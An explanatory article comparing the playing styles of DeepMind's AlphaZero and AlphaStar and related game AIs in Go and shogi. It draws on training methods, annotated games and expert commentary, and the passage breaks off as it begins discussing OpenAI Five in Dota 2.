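# Do AI systems trained in different games share a common playing style?

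## The claim and the two systems behind it

AlphaZero and AlphaStar are game-playing AI systems from DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). David Silver and colleagues described it in the journal *Science* in 2018. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game that is also played professionally. In December 2018 it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest professionals, 5–0, and DeepMind presented the result in a broadcast the following January.

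People who follow game-playing AIs have remarked that AlphaStar's tactics in StarCraft II resembled AlphaZero's in chess and, more broadly, that such AIs share a recognisable style. The claim is surprising because the two games have no moves in common. It is also vague, and the evidence needed to settle it depends on what it means.

### Where the claim comes from

The version of the claim that pairs AlphaStar with AlphaZero circulates as an informal observation, with no identifiable first source and no known published test.

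The closest remark with a name and a date concerns a different set of systems. During the January 2019 broadcast, the writer Gwern Branwen, posting on Reddit as gwern, noted in a running list that people very often used the word "relentless" to describe AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. AlphaGo was DeepMind's earlier Go program, and OpenAI Five was rival lab OpenAI's system for the team video game Dota 2. AlphaZero and chess do not appear in the note, which records only people's choice of words, with no count of who used "relentless" or how often. Another poster in the same discussion compared the systems' behaviour, arguing that superhuman control makes units that shoot from a distance unusually valuable, and that AlphaStar's preference for them felt similar to OpenAI's preference for long-range characters in Dota.

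In *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a discussion thread on the StarCraft site TL.net, one poster wrote that people had thought they knew how to play chess and Dota, but that both games turned out to call for much more aggression, including sacrifices. The poster was arguing about what an AlphaStar trained without human games might discover, and did not attribute this style to the AlphaStar that DeepMind had just shown.

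Several people who compared the two systems drew a contrast. In the same thread, a user called Xitah recalled that grandmasters had found AlphaZero's games beautiful, and complained that AlphaStar could get away with poor decisions because it could control so many units at once. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, under *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found AlphaStar's victory "much less satisfying than AlphaZero". The news site ZME Science (2019) credited AlphaZero with a "unique style" that came from playing only itself, and said AlphaStar had learned from the best humans. MaNa, in his statement in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), spoke of "a very human style of gameplay". These comments show that the resemblance was not obvious to everyone who watched, but they don't refute the claim. Xitah's complaint was about speed of control, and two players who differ in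 that can still have similar styles.

### What the two games ask of a player

In chess, two players take turns moving one piece on a board that both can see in full. A player usually has a few dozen legal moves to choose from. Captured pieces do not come back. A pawn that reaches the far side can become a new piece, but this is rare before the late stages. The game ends when one king cannot escape capture or when neither side can make progress.

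In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Oriol Vinyals*, Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar project, explained StarCraft by comparing it to chess. The map is the board, but each player starts with only a few workers, gathers minerals and gas, and decides how much to spend on a bigger economy and how much on an army. The other side of the map is hidden, so a player must send units to scout, which can reveal information to the opponent. Both sides act continuously instead of taking turns, so fast and accurate clicking is part of the skill. A player loses when all of their buildings are gone.

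Players call the management of the economy "macro" and the control of individual units in a fight "micro". Each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, with different units and buildings. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that a player has about 10 to the power of 26 possible choices at each step and takes thousands of actions in a game of roughly ten minutes. No single strategy is best, because strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and this shaped how DeepMind trained the system.

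### Policies, values, search and self-play

A *policy*, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of taking action a in situation s. Here the rule is a neural network. A *value estimate* is the network's prediction of the final result from the current situation. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a value near +1 predicts a win.

*Tree search* works like a chess player thinking "if I go there, she goes there". The program tries a move on an internal copy of the game, followed by possible replies and replies to those. It then evaluates the resulting positions and uses them to rate the first move. This works well when the program has the exact rules and can see the whole position. It suits StarCraft less well, because the opponent's position is hidden and the game doesn't pause while a player thinks.

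In *self-play*, a system learns by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. It needs no human examples, and its opponent improves at the same pace.

### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero began with the rules of chess and a network whose settings were random. Its training was a loop.

At each position, the network produced a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the position's value. A tree search used the probabilities to select which lines to explore and the value estimates to evaluate the positions they led to. Over many explorations, the search visited some moves far more often than others, and these visit counts formed a second, better set of move probabilities. AlphaZero sampled its move from that set, played both sides this way, and recorded who won.

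The network then learned from the finished games. Let p be the network's move probabilities, q the improved probabilities from the search, v the value estimate and r the actual result. Training reduced the quantity

(r − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a)

together with a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The first part pulls the value estimate towards what really happened. The second pulls the network's instinctive move choices towards the choices it reached after searching. A better network makes for a better search, which in turn supplies better targets, and so the loop climbs. AlphaZero went on searching when it played matches, so every move it made against an opponent came from the network and the search together.

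No human game entered at any point. Whatever tendencies AlphaZero has, it got them from the rules, the reward, the network and the search.

### How AlphaStar learned StarCraft II

AlphaStar first learned by imitating people. Vinyals and colleagues took 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent of the ranking and trained a network for each race to predict, step by step, what the human did next. They also summarised the player's strategy in each game by listing the first twenty buildings and units in order, along with what the player had made over the whole game. The network usually received this summary as an input, so that it learned many ways of playing rather than an average of them. A second round of training used only 16,000 winning games by very strong players. After imitation alone, the networks ranked above about 84 per cent of human players.

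Next came reinforcement learning, in which the network played games and adjusted itself towards whatever had led to reward. The main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no bonus for winning quickly. Two other parts of the training kept AlphaStar close to human play. In some games it received an extra reward for following a strategy summary drawn from a human recording. Throughout training, it was also penalised whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network.

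These pressures made the system much stronger. Vinyals and colleagues ran a smaller test on one map with one race, and measured strength in Elo points, the rating scale also used in chess. The version with every use of human data reached 1,540. One that started from the imitation network, but without the penalty or the strategy summaries, reached 1,020, and one with no human data reached 149. Their explanation is that random exploration almost never finds the thousands of correct steps needed to build, say, an air force and use it well.

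Plain self-play has another weakness in a game of circular strategies. A learner can discover B to beat A, then C to beat B, then return to A, and never improve. DeepMind's answer was *league training*, AlphaStar's form of self-play, in which many agents with different aims train against one another. The league regularly stored frozen copies of its members as permanent opponents, and by the end it had produced almost 900 of them. It had three kinds of learner:

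- Main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They played 35 per cent of their games by ordinary self-play and 50 per cent against frozen past players, with a bias towards the hardest ones.
- Main exploiters, also one for each race, played only the current main agents and looked for holes in their play.
- League exploiters, two for each race, looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

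The chance that agent A meets frozen player B is proportional to (1 − P)^k, where P is the probability that A beats B and k is a positive number that sets how strong the bias towards hard opponents is. A therefore never plays an opponent that it always beats.

Training took 44 days. During matches, AlphaStar chose each action directly from its policy network, without tree search. It used its value estimate only in training, when the estimate was also based on the opponent's view of the game. A separate layer capped AlphaStar at 22 actions in any five seconds. The final agents played under anonymous accounts on the official online ladder and ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players.

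The system people were watching when they called AlphaStar "relentless" was older than this late 2019 version and somewhat different. According to DeepMind, it trained for 14 days, played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and in the matches it won could observe everything in its units' sight without moving a camera. Some of its agents had individual goals, such as building more of a particular unit. DeepMind drew the match agents without replacement from the least exploitable mixture of league members, so the professionals faced a series of related networks, and "AlphaStar's style" in January 2019 refers to the style of that group.

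### What the two systems share

| | AlphaZero in chess | AlphaStar (late 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | DeepMind | DeepMind |
| Learner | Deep neural network with policy and value outputs | Deep neural network with policy and value outputs |
| Main reward | Win, draw or loss | Win, draw or loss |
| Other pressures | None towards human play | Rewards and a penalty that favour human-like play |
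| Starting point | Rules and random weights | Imitation of human games |
| Training opponents | Itself | A league of current and past agents |
| Tree search | In training and in matches | None |
| View of the game | Complete | Partial |
| Timing | Turns | Continuous |

The two systems also had people in common. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver*, Lex Fridman introduced Silver as lead researcher on AlphaZero and co-leader of the AlphaStar effort. In its October 2019 post on the finished AlphaStar, DeepMind (2019) named AlphaGo and AlphaZero among the earlier successes of the same general approach. DeepMind was describing a shared method there and did not comment on how the systems play.

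The differences between the two systems make a common style hard to explain. DeepMind deliberately kept AlphaStar close to human habits throughout training, so for AlphaStar it is at best half true that both systems taught themselves and therefore arrived at the same inhuman way of playing. Search cannot be the common factor either, because AlphaStar did not use it.

### Style, and three readings of the claim

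*Style* here means a player's stable tendencies in choosing among moves that are about equally good. Suppose that in some situation several moves lead to nearly the same expected result and the rest are worse. The total probability a policy gives to the good moves reflects its strength. Its style is how it divides that probability among them, if it does so similarly across many situations. For example, a chess player may have two equally good moves, one that keeps an extra pawn and one that gives it back for more active pieces. Nearly always choosing the active pieces in such cases is a matter of style, but giving up the pawn when that loses the game is a weakness.

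The distinction is harder to draw in StarCraft. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2019) described "AlphaStar's style, so to speak" as constant production of workers, even when this delayed a second base, and large numbers of Stalkers, a mobile unit that shoots from range. He found neither habit entirely new, and he suspected that the Stalkers might work only for a player with superhuman control. If he was right, the Stalkers were AlphaStar's best option rather than one of several good ones, and a human who declined to copy them would be showing good sense rather than a different taste. "About equally good" therefore has to mean about equally good for the player in question.

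Under this definition, the claim that game-playing AIs share a style can mean three things, each requiring a different amount of evidence. It is easy to shift from the weakest meaning to the strongest without noticing.

The *descriptive reading* is that observers use the same words for AIs in different games. It would be true if, for instance, "relentless" appeared more often in commentary on AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar than in commentary on human champions of the same games. The remark by gwern supports only this reading, and only as one attentive person's impression.

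The *behavioural reading* is that AIs in different games share measurable tendencies that equally strong other players lack. It would be true if AlphaZero gave up material for freedom of movement more often than other chess players of its strength, and AlphaStar sacrificed units for the same kind of gain more often than human players of its rank. The comparison with equally strong players matters most because any very strong player makes few mistakes and rarely lets an advantage slip, which may be all that a losing player means by "relentless".

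The *causal reading* is that those shared tendencies come from something the systems have in common, not from the games. It presupposes the behavioural reading, because there must be a shared tendency to explain. The original systems were rewarded almost only for the result. Suppose engineers retrained both with a reward that also counted surviving pieces or units. If the shared tendency to sacrifice then disappeared in both chess and StarCraft, that would be good evidence that the original reward had produced it. If the tendency remained, the reward would be ruled out as the explanation, leaving the other things the two systems share, or the games themselves, as possible causes.

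## AlphaZero's chess and AlphaStar's StarCraft side by side

AlphaZero's reputation as a chess player comes mostly from its games against Stockfish, the program that won the main computer chess championship in 2016. Stockfish searched about 60 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that strong human players and programmers had written and tuned. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 a second and scored them with its neural network. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a match of 1,000 games in which AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839.

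The fullest account of how AlphaZero played chess is *Game Changer* (2019), by two English players, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan. The book drew on 2,350 games against Stockfish, according to *Book review*, a notice on Chess.com. DeepMind supplied the games, and one of its researchers reviewed the chess content, so the account is well informed but not independent. The book also teaches through selected games, which can show that AlphaZero had a particular habit but are poor evidence of how much more often it had that habit than other strong players did.

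### AlphaZero's habits in chess

Players usually count *material* by giving a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A sacrifice gives up points for something else, such as mobility, the room the other pieces have to move. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage in several of its games against Stockfish. Matthew Lai, a DeepMind engineer on the project, gave Sadler and Regan two possible reasons. The first is that a neural network can learn to give mobility a high weight only in the right positions. A traditional program applies the same rule nearly everywhere, so its programmers must keep the weight low to avoid doing harm where mobility matters little. The second is that AlphaZero maximises its expected score, so extra material counts only as far as it helps AlphaZero win.

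AlphaZero often combined sacrifices with restricting its opponent. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's post about the system (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), Sadler describes play that increases the mobility of AlphaZero's own pieces and reduces that of its opponent's. In one of his examples, AlphaZero had a far-advanced pawn that looked useful for the endgame. It let Stockfish's knight leave to capture that pawn, and used the time to push other pawns forward until they shut Stockfish's king into a corner. Sadler had expected it to trade bishop for knight, a quieter option that he thought "probably wasn't a bad plan". This is close to a pure case of style as defined here, a choice between two reasonable plans, but that reading depends on Sadler's judgement that the two were close. If AlphaZero's search rated the quieter option much lower, the choice was a matter of strength.

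AlphaZero also often advanced a *rook's pawn*, the pawn that starts at the edge of the board in front of a rook, and placed it close to the enemy king, a habit that club players could spot at once. *Book review* points out that most people would fear wasting time and leaving the pawn weak. Despite this aggression, AlphaZero was careful with its own king, and the same review found that it took time to cover its weaknesses before launching a final attack.

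### One game against Stockfish

All of these habits appear in one game from the 2017 match, a game Sadler and Regan call "Risky rooks". *Game changer*, a chess column in *The Spectator*, gives every move (Keene, 2019). AlphaZero played White. Chess players name each square by its column, a to h from White's left, and its row, 1 to 8 from White's side.

AlphaZero offered a pawn on move 6, and Stockfish took it two moves later. By move 29 both of AlphaZero's rooks stood deep in Stockfish's half of the board, on d6 and f6. Rooks are usually easy to chase away from such squares, but AlphaZero had just traded off the bishop that could best have attacked them. It then advanced its h-pawn to h4 on move 31, h5 on move 36 and h6 on move 42, where the pawn kept Stockfish's king off g7.

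On move 44 Stockfish's queen captured a second pawn. AlphaZero attacked the queen with a rook, and the queen retreated to h8, in the corner beside its king. Sadler's engines still chose this retreat after six hours or more of analysis, so it was not an obvious blunder. Two moves later AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight, which Keene calls Stockfish's only useful active piece. By the usual piece values, AlphaZero was now four points behind.

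The count was misleading because so much of Black's material could not move. AlphaZero put its remaining rook on f6, and Stockfish replied by placing a rook beside its king. From then on the king had no legal move. Stockfish's queen could go only to g7 or f6, and AlphaZero could capture it on either square. AlphaZero advanced another pawn to guard its rook, which freed its own queen to capture a pawn on the far side of the board. Stockfish then gave up its queen for the rook and lost soon afterwards, having checked AlphaZero's king once in the whole game.

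The game is evidence of what AlphaZero could do, but it is a showpiece. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of the 100 games in the 2017 match, and DeepMind at first published only ten. The opening sacrifice was not new. A Lichess blog post that appears to discuss the same game identifies the sacrifice as the Polugaevsky Gambit, and Lichess' *Double pawn sacrifice* adds that Kasparov had also used it. The boxed-in king had a precedent too. AlphaZero's rook move to f6 reminded Sadler of a game from 2000 in which Judit Polgar put her queen on the same square and paralysed her opponent's king and rook.

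A brilliant move may also reveal little about style. Sadler and Regan print AlphaZero's calculations for a position in another game, where it had already given up two pawns. The network's first choice was a bishop move, with a probability of about 30 per cent, against 10 per cent for a pawn push in the centre. After a short search of 64 positions, the expected score was 60 per cent for the bishop move and 87 per cent for the push, which AlphaZero eventually played. On those early figures the push was simply the better move, and AlphaZero found it by searching.

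### Kasparov's comparison

Garry Kasparov, the thirteenth world champion, wrote in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (2018), an editorial for *Science*, that AlphaZero had "a dynamic, open style like my own". He saw it put active pieces ahead of material and choose positions that looked risky to him, whereas the conventional wisdom had been that machines would approach perfection through endless dry manoeuvring and draws. Keene reports that Sadler and Regan also compared AlphaZero's style to Kasparov's. The Week in Chess' *Game Changer (AlphaZero)* quotes Sadler as saying that AlphaZero "plays like a human on fire".

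If Kasparov is right, these habits distinguish AlphaZero and some attacking humans from other players, including the engine Stockfish, rather than AIs from people. In DeepMind's post, Sadler likewise contrasted AlphaZero with traditional programs, which he said could drift when a position had no solution they could calculate. Silver and colleagues instead called the style unorthodox in the same post and credited it to learning without the norms of human play. Both descriptions can be partly true. AlphaZero rediscovered common human openings during training, and Lai told Sadler and Regan that it later dropped some because it had found ways to refute them.

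Kasparov argued that programs usually reflect the priorities of their programmers, but AlphaZero programs itself, and so "its style reflects the truth". On this view, AlphaZero's play resembles Kasparov's because active play is good chess, which would give no reason to expect a similar style in StarCraft.

Correct play in chess probably leaves room for different styles. Silver and colleagues note a common belief that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. If so, every move that keeps the draw is equally correct in theory, and correctness alone cannot explain why a player keeps choosing the active one. Kasparov's comparison is one expert's impression of games that AlphaZero mostly won. It would be stronger evidence if someone had mixed AlphaZero's games with those of several champions, removed the names, and asked grandmasters which ones belonged together.

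Such a test would now need old games for comparison, because other players have copied AlphaZero, and a habit that was distinctive in 2017 may no longer be. The magazine New In Chess describes Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, successfully using AlphaZero's way of pushing the h-pawn. *A model Grunfeld for White* (Sadler, 2021) describes another program, Komodo, pushing its rook's pawns "AlphaZero-style".

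### AlphaStar's habits in StarCraft II

Irpan based his description of AlphaStar's style on the matches that DeepMind broadcast in January 2019. AlphaStar had beaten MaNa and also won five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who was not playing his usual race.

AlphaStar's first habit was to keep building workers until its starting base could use no more. Human players often stop earlier and spend the money on a second base, because each extra worker at a base adds less income than the one before. Irpan thought AlphaStar's habit was reasonable, because a player with spare workers suffers less when the enemy kills some of them.

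AlphaStar's second habit was to mass Stalkers and use them to harass. Stalkers can gain an ability called Blink, which lets them jump a short distance into or out of a fight. AlphaStar used them to attack from the sides, withdraw and attack again until the enemy army was weak enough for one decisive battle. Human players normally respond with Immortals, which eventually beat Stalkers. AlphaStar seemed to get around this by attacking before that response could take effect. In the fourth game against MaNa, it used Stalkers to wear down even the Immortals, at times running hit-and-run attacks with three separate groups at once.

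### The dispute over superhuman control

Those attacks started an argument about fairness. Irpan, citing a Reddit Q&A, says AlphaStar was limited to 600 actions a minute over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over 60 seconds. The 60-second limit is modest for a professional. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, while MaNa averaged 390.

AlphaStar's limit of 600 actions a minute over 5 seconds still allowed faster bursts, because it could use all 50 permitted actions in the first two seconds, a rate of 1,500 a minute. Viewers saw bursts of 900 and even 1,500. Humans can also click very fast for a moment, but many of their clicks are repeats, while AlphaStar's could all be precise and useful. DeepMind later clarified in its post that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both professionals.

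DeepMind still concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Its evidence was AlphaStar's low average click rate, a reaction delay of about 350 milliseconds, and a new version with a restricted view that scored almost as well in internal tests. None of this rules out that bursts of fast clicking decided particular battles. Irpan agreed that the control was unfair, but was impressed by AlphaStar's judgement of when to advance and when to retreat. He suggested tightening the limits, since an agent that relied on Stalker control would then have to learn something else.

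Vinyals and colleagues later ran an experiment that bears on his suggestion, training agents under different action limits in their simplified one-map setting. The agent with the limit they finally adopted reached 1,540 Elo points, compared with 1,411 for twice that limit and 1,392 for no limit. They suggest that agents allowed more actions may refine how they fight and learn fewer strategies. If that is right, part of what people called AlphaStar's style in January came from the limits its engineers had set.

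### Which AlphaStar?

AlphaStar's one defeat in the demonstration came after its ten wins, when MaNa beat a new version in a live exhibition game. This version was a prototype with only seven days of training, and it had to move a camera around the map, as humans do. DeepMind had rated the camera version above 7,000 on its internal scale, higher than either professional, so strength inside the league did not guarantee a win over a person. One game is not enough to tell whether the camera, the short training or MaNa's experience from five earlier games caused the loss.

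The name AlphaStar therefore covers several players:

| | January match agents | Camera prototype | Final agents, late 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Up to 14 days in the league | 7 days | 44 days |
| View | Everything its units could see | Through a camera | Through a camera |
| Races played | Protoss | Protoss | All three |
| Opponents | TLO and MaNa | MaNa | Players on the online ladder |
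| Result | 10 wins in 10 games | 1 loss | Above 99.8 per cent of players |

Even the January agents differed from one another. TLO faced a wide variety of units and opening plans, and MaNa saw different strategies in almost every game. If an agent's individual goal was to build more of a particular unit, its frequent use of that unit reflected its trainers' instructions and is not evidence of what AI players tend to do on their own. Strategies in the league also changed over time, as early agents favoured risky surprise attacks and later ones dropped these for approaches such as building a larger workforce.

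The agents in the later league show the same spread of styles. Vinyals and colleagues plot which units the Protoss agents built during training. The exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in other agents' play, switched rapidly between very different armies, while the main agents did not. All of them had the same kind of network and the same basic learning method, but they trained against different opponents and restarted from the imitation network at different rates. Those differences were enough to produce very different play, which counts against the idea that the method gives every agent the same style.

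The main agents could also change their play on request, because they were trained to follow a summary of a human strategy. To test the league, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on 17 hand-picked strategies, including an early attack with defensive cannons and a quick move to flying units. In the public ladder games, they gave the final agents no summary and let them choose their strategies. Those games are the best record of AlphaStar's own tendencies, though a penalty for straying from the imitation network had shaped them during training.

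TLO, who had joined the project and is an author of the 2019 paper, said the new limits made AlphaStar feel "very different from the initial show match in January". He thought its control was excellent but no longer superhuman. The measured action rates support this. Playing Protoss, the final agent averaged 187 effective actions a minute and peaked at 587, while human Protoss players averaged 165 and peaked at 1,814.

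A comparison with AlphaZero therefore depends on which version of AlphaStar is used. The remarks about a resemblance came from the January matches, where unusual control shaped the play most. The final agents make a fairer comparison, but Irpan's description may not fit them.

### Giving up material for activity

In StarCraft, the closest equivalent to material is a player's workers, buildings, army units and unspent resources. A sacrifice would then mean deliberately losing some of these for a better position. DeepMind gives one example that seems to fit, in which some agents in the league learned to sacrifice two Oracles, a flying unit, to disrupt an opponent's workers and economy.

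The resemblance is weaker than it first appears. AlphaZero gave up a rook for a less valuable knight to leave Black's pieces passive, and it stayed behind in material for several moves. An Oracle attack is closer to an ordinary trade in which one side hopes to come out ahead, because it takes material from the opponent by killing workers and reducing income. Losing units is also less serious in StarCraft, because a player can build more.

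Sacrifice is the weakest of the proposed parallels. AlphaZero's sacrifices can be checked in published games, where anyone can count the pieces. The evidence for AlphaStar is one example in a company's post, which does not say how often the agents made such sacrifices or whether any of them did so against a professional. AlphaStar's best-known tactic avoids losses, because Blink allows a Stalker to escape from a fight and return to it. The large workforce does not look like a sacrifice either, since AlphaStar was accumulating material in exchange for a later second base.

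### Restricting the opponent

Restriction is easy to define in chess as the number of legal moves the opponent has or, better, the number that don't immediately lose something. In "Risky rooks" both numbers fell sharply, and they stayed low because the pawn remained on h6 and the rook on f6.

A StarCraft player can restrict an opponent by keeping the enemy army at home, preventing new bases, or killing workers to reduce income. AlphaStar's three groups of Stalkers plausibly kept MaNa's army at home, since he had to keep answering attacks and had less freedom to start his own. At this level of description the two systems look alike, and this is the strongest of the three parallels.

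The means were very different, though. The rules of chess kept Black's queen from leaving the corner safely, so a faster or calmer player would have been just as stuck. MaNa's units could still move almost anywhere, but he lacked the time and attention to command them all, and AlphaStar had an advantage in both. An opponent who could control three battles at once might have coped with the same attacks. Until someone measures how much of MaNa's army AlphaStar tied down and compares that with what strong human players achieve, the evidence consists of Irpan's and other viewers' descriptions of a few fights.

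### Steady pressure

Steady pressure is the easiest parallel to see and the closest in meaning to "relentless". Sadler saw a "very human sense of consistent purpose" in AlphaZero's play from the first move. AlphaStar never stopped making workers and kept returning to attack.

AlphaZero often built up pressure slowly. Carlsen imagined that in one of his own positions it would have pushed one pawn twice and then "very slowly" tried to bring up two others. In "Risky rooks" its first rook reached f6 on move 22, and the game lasted until move 60. The AlphaStar that Irpan described attacked more quickly, because its Stalkers would lose their value if the opponent had time to prepare. A chess player who attacked like that AlphaStar would remind few people of AlphaZero, although both systems could be called relentless.

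People mostly saw the systems' wins, which also makes this parallel look stronger, because one-sided wins look relentless whoever plays them. The January audience saw AlphaStar win ten games and lose one. The celebrated AlphaZero games are wins too, although more than four in five games of the long match were draws. The opponents also differed, since AlphaZero's published games were against a program that does not tire or panic and AlphaStar's were against people.

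Further matches are easy to find when the descriptions are this loose. AlphaStar's spare workers protected it against raids, and AlphaZero covered its weaknesses before attacking, so one could say that both secured themselves first. Nobody seems to have proposed this parallel, but it is about as convincing as the others. This suggests that some matches would turn up by chance between almost any two strong players.

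Better evidence could come from the published games. DeepMind has released 210 of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish and all eleven games from the AlphaStar demonstration, and Vinyals and colleagues published every game that AlphaStar played on the ladder.

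## Whether the resemblance extends to Go, shogi, Dota 2, poker and Stratego

Two systems may resemble each other by chance, so the claim that game-playing AIs share a style needs support from other games. Barba (2021), in *What Can We Learn From 4 Superhuman, Game-Playing AIs?*, compared AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaStar and the poker program Pluribus, and concluded that AIs "show great variety in their approaches". Barba did notice that they generally exploit any edge a game offers, however small, but that describes strength more than style.

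### Go: calm against people, wild in self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones never move, but a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. A later version, Master, won all 60 of its online games against professionals around the start of 2017, and AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017.

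Barba writes that people who watched these games thought AlphaGo's style was peaceful and simple, because it backed down from fights and won by small margins. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, described Master similarly in American Go E-Journal's *Redmond’s AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017). He admired how it simplified complicated positions, but was disturbed by its tendency to lose several points late in the game and then win by the smallest possible margin. AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie by half a point.

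After that match DeepMind (2017) published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. The world champion Shi Yue said they were how he imagined games from far in the future. Barba calls them aggressive, complex and wild. According to Redmond's commentary for American Go E-Journal, White abandoned a group of stones in the second game to attack in the centre, and the fighting lasted until the end. Abandoning a group is about as close as Go comes to AlphaZero's sacrifices in chess, although strong human players also do it to gain something elsewhere.

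The simplest explanation for the opposite labels is that the same policy can produce calm games when AlphaGo is ahead and wild ones when the game is close. AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning, not its margin, so once it has a clear lead, a simple move is as good as a complicated one. Against people, it was nearly always ahead early. When two copies of AlphaGo play each other, neither often gets such a lead, and each has to counter the other's moves because a quiet move may lose the advantage.

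Games between Master and AlphaGo Zero, a stronger version that learned without human games, fit this explanation. In American Go E-Journal's *Redmond Reviews* (2018), Redmond said that Zero controlled the game against Master just as Master had controlled games against humans, and that much of Zero's calculation never appeared on the board. In another game, Master seemed to Redmond to be "closing up shop", as it had when it was beating professionals, and he wondered whether it had misread a 60-move sequence. If he was right, the calm play depends on the system's estimate of the result, even when that estimate is wrong.

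The contrast between calm and wild games is less clear than Barba suggests. The self-play games came from a version about five months newer than the Master that played online, and Redmond thought AlphaGo had changed dramatically in between. There are also exceptions on both sides. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) describes the first game against Lee as full of complex fighting from which AlphaGo did not back down, while American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2020) calls the 48th self-play game "relatively peaceful".

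Labels such as "relentless" and "calm", when drawn from games against weaker opponents, mostly describe how a system plays when it is winning. A more useful label would include the circumstances, such as "simplifies once its value estimate passes 90 per cent". Researchers could check that label in any game where the system reports a value estimate.

Master and Zero also differed in strategy. Redmond said that Master often tried to dominate the centre early, while Zero had a strong bias for territory, though he found a similar "taste" in how Zero and the version that beat Ke Jie handled certain corner invasions. Since two Go programs from the same laboratory can differ in how they treat the centre, a style that extends to chess and StarCraft must be more general than a preference for where to play. DeepMind described AlphaGo's strategy as flexible and open-minded, but that description seems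 broad enough to fit almost any strong program.

### A measurement of tension in Go

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how unsettled a Go position is, which allows a partial check on the idea that weak opponents make for calm games. They treat each connected group of stones, and each area that both players still contest, as a point in a network. The link between two of these points, i and j, has the strength

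w(i, j) = e^(−d/L) × |mean(Δᵢ Δⱼ)| × √(Eᵢ Eⱼ) / 19

Here d is the distance between i and j on the board, and L is a length that shrinks as the board fills up. Δᵢ measures how far adding a stone at a random empty point shifts the prediction of who will own i, averaged over many such stones. The prediction comes from KataGo, an open-source program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. E is a weight based on the empty points around a group or the size of a contested area. The *tension* of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all these strengths. It is high when many groups and areas depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several of them.

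Cerioli and colleagues found high tension in games between a strong program and a weak one, so a gap in strength is not enough to make a game calm. They had KataGo play against itself with 1,000 visits per move for one side and 2 for the other, where a visit is one step of the tree search. The stronger side won by an average of 58 points, and the games were tactically unstable. They attributed this instability to the stronger side punishing overambitious moves across the board. They also found more tension in 200 games from computer tournaments, whose entrants ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, than in games between modern professionals, even when the final margins were similar.

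AlphaGo's calm wins over professionals therefore did not follow automatically from facing weaker players. Master gave points away and won narrowly, while KataGo won by 58 points. Simplifying when ahead may be a real tendency of Master, but it does not seem to be common to Go programs in general. The comparison is loose, because a losing professional plays very differently from a program that barely searches, and a position with high tension does not necessarily look wild to a spectator.

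Between strong and evenly matched players the differences were much smaller. Games played by Leela Zero, another open-source neural program, had slightly more tension than professional games since 2016, which had more than professional games from 2000 to 2015. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people settle their vulnerable groups early because they can keep only so much in mind, and that programs don't need to. Of everything observers have noticed in Go, this comes closest to a measured tendency specific to programs. But the programs are also stronger than the people, and professionals who train with programs have been closing the gap.

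The finding does not transfer easily to other games. By a similar measure, tension rises with skill in chess but falls with skill in Go. Beginners in Go create more tension because they crowd their stones together and fight over them.

### Shogi: the king in the centre

AlphaZero allows a better comparison than most systems because the same algorithm learned both chess and shogi. Shogi, like chess, is won by trapping the king, but captured pieces change sides and can return to the board, so attackers do not run short of material. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion.

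Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles, said in comments for DeepMind that some of AlphaZero's moves, such as bringing the king to the centre of the board, went against shogi theory. To a human, these moves seemed to put AlphaZero in danger, yet it stayed in control. In chess, Silver and colleagues count king safety among the common human ideas that AlphaZero discovered for itself, and the reviewer of *Game Changer* noticed how careful it was with its king before an attack.

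So the algorithm had no fixed way of handling kings. It learned how to use the piece from the rules of each game, which weakens the case for a style that comes from the training method. A defender of the common style could answer that Habu and Kasparov were describing the same trait, a readiness to enter positions that people find frightening, since Kasparov also saw AlphaZero choose positions that looked risky to him.

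This trait depends on the people as much as on AlphaZero. If human players overestimate one danger in shogi and another in chess, any player who judges both correctly will seem brave in both games. Habu's remark also doesn't include a count of how often the king went to the centre. DeepMind has released 100 of the shogi games, so anyone could check this and compare the count with games by strong humans and by Elmo.

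### OpenAI Five in Dota 2

Dota 2 is a real-time game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the other side's base. OpenAI Five used five networks, one for each hero.

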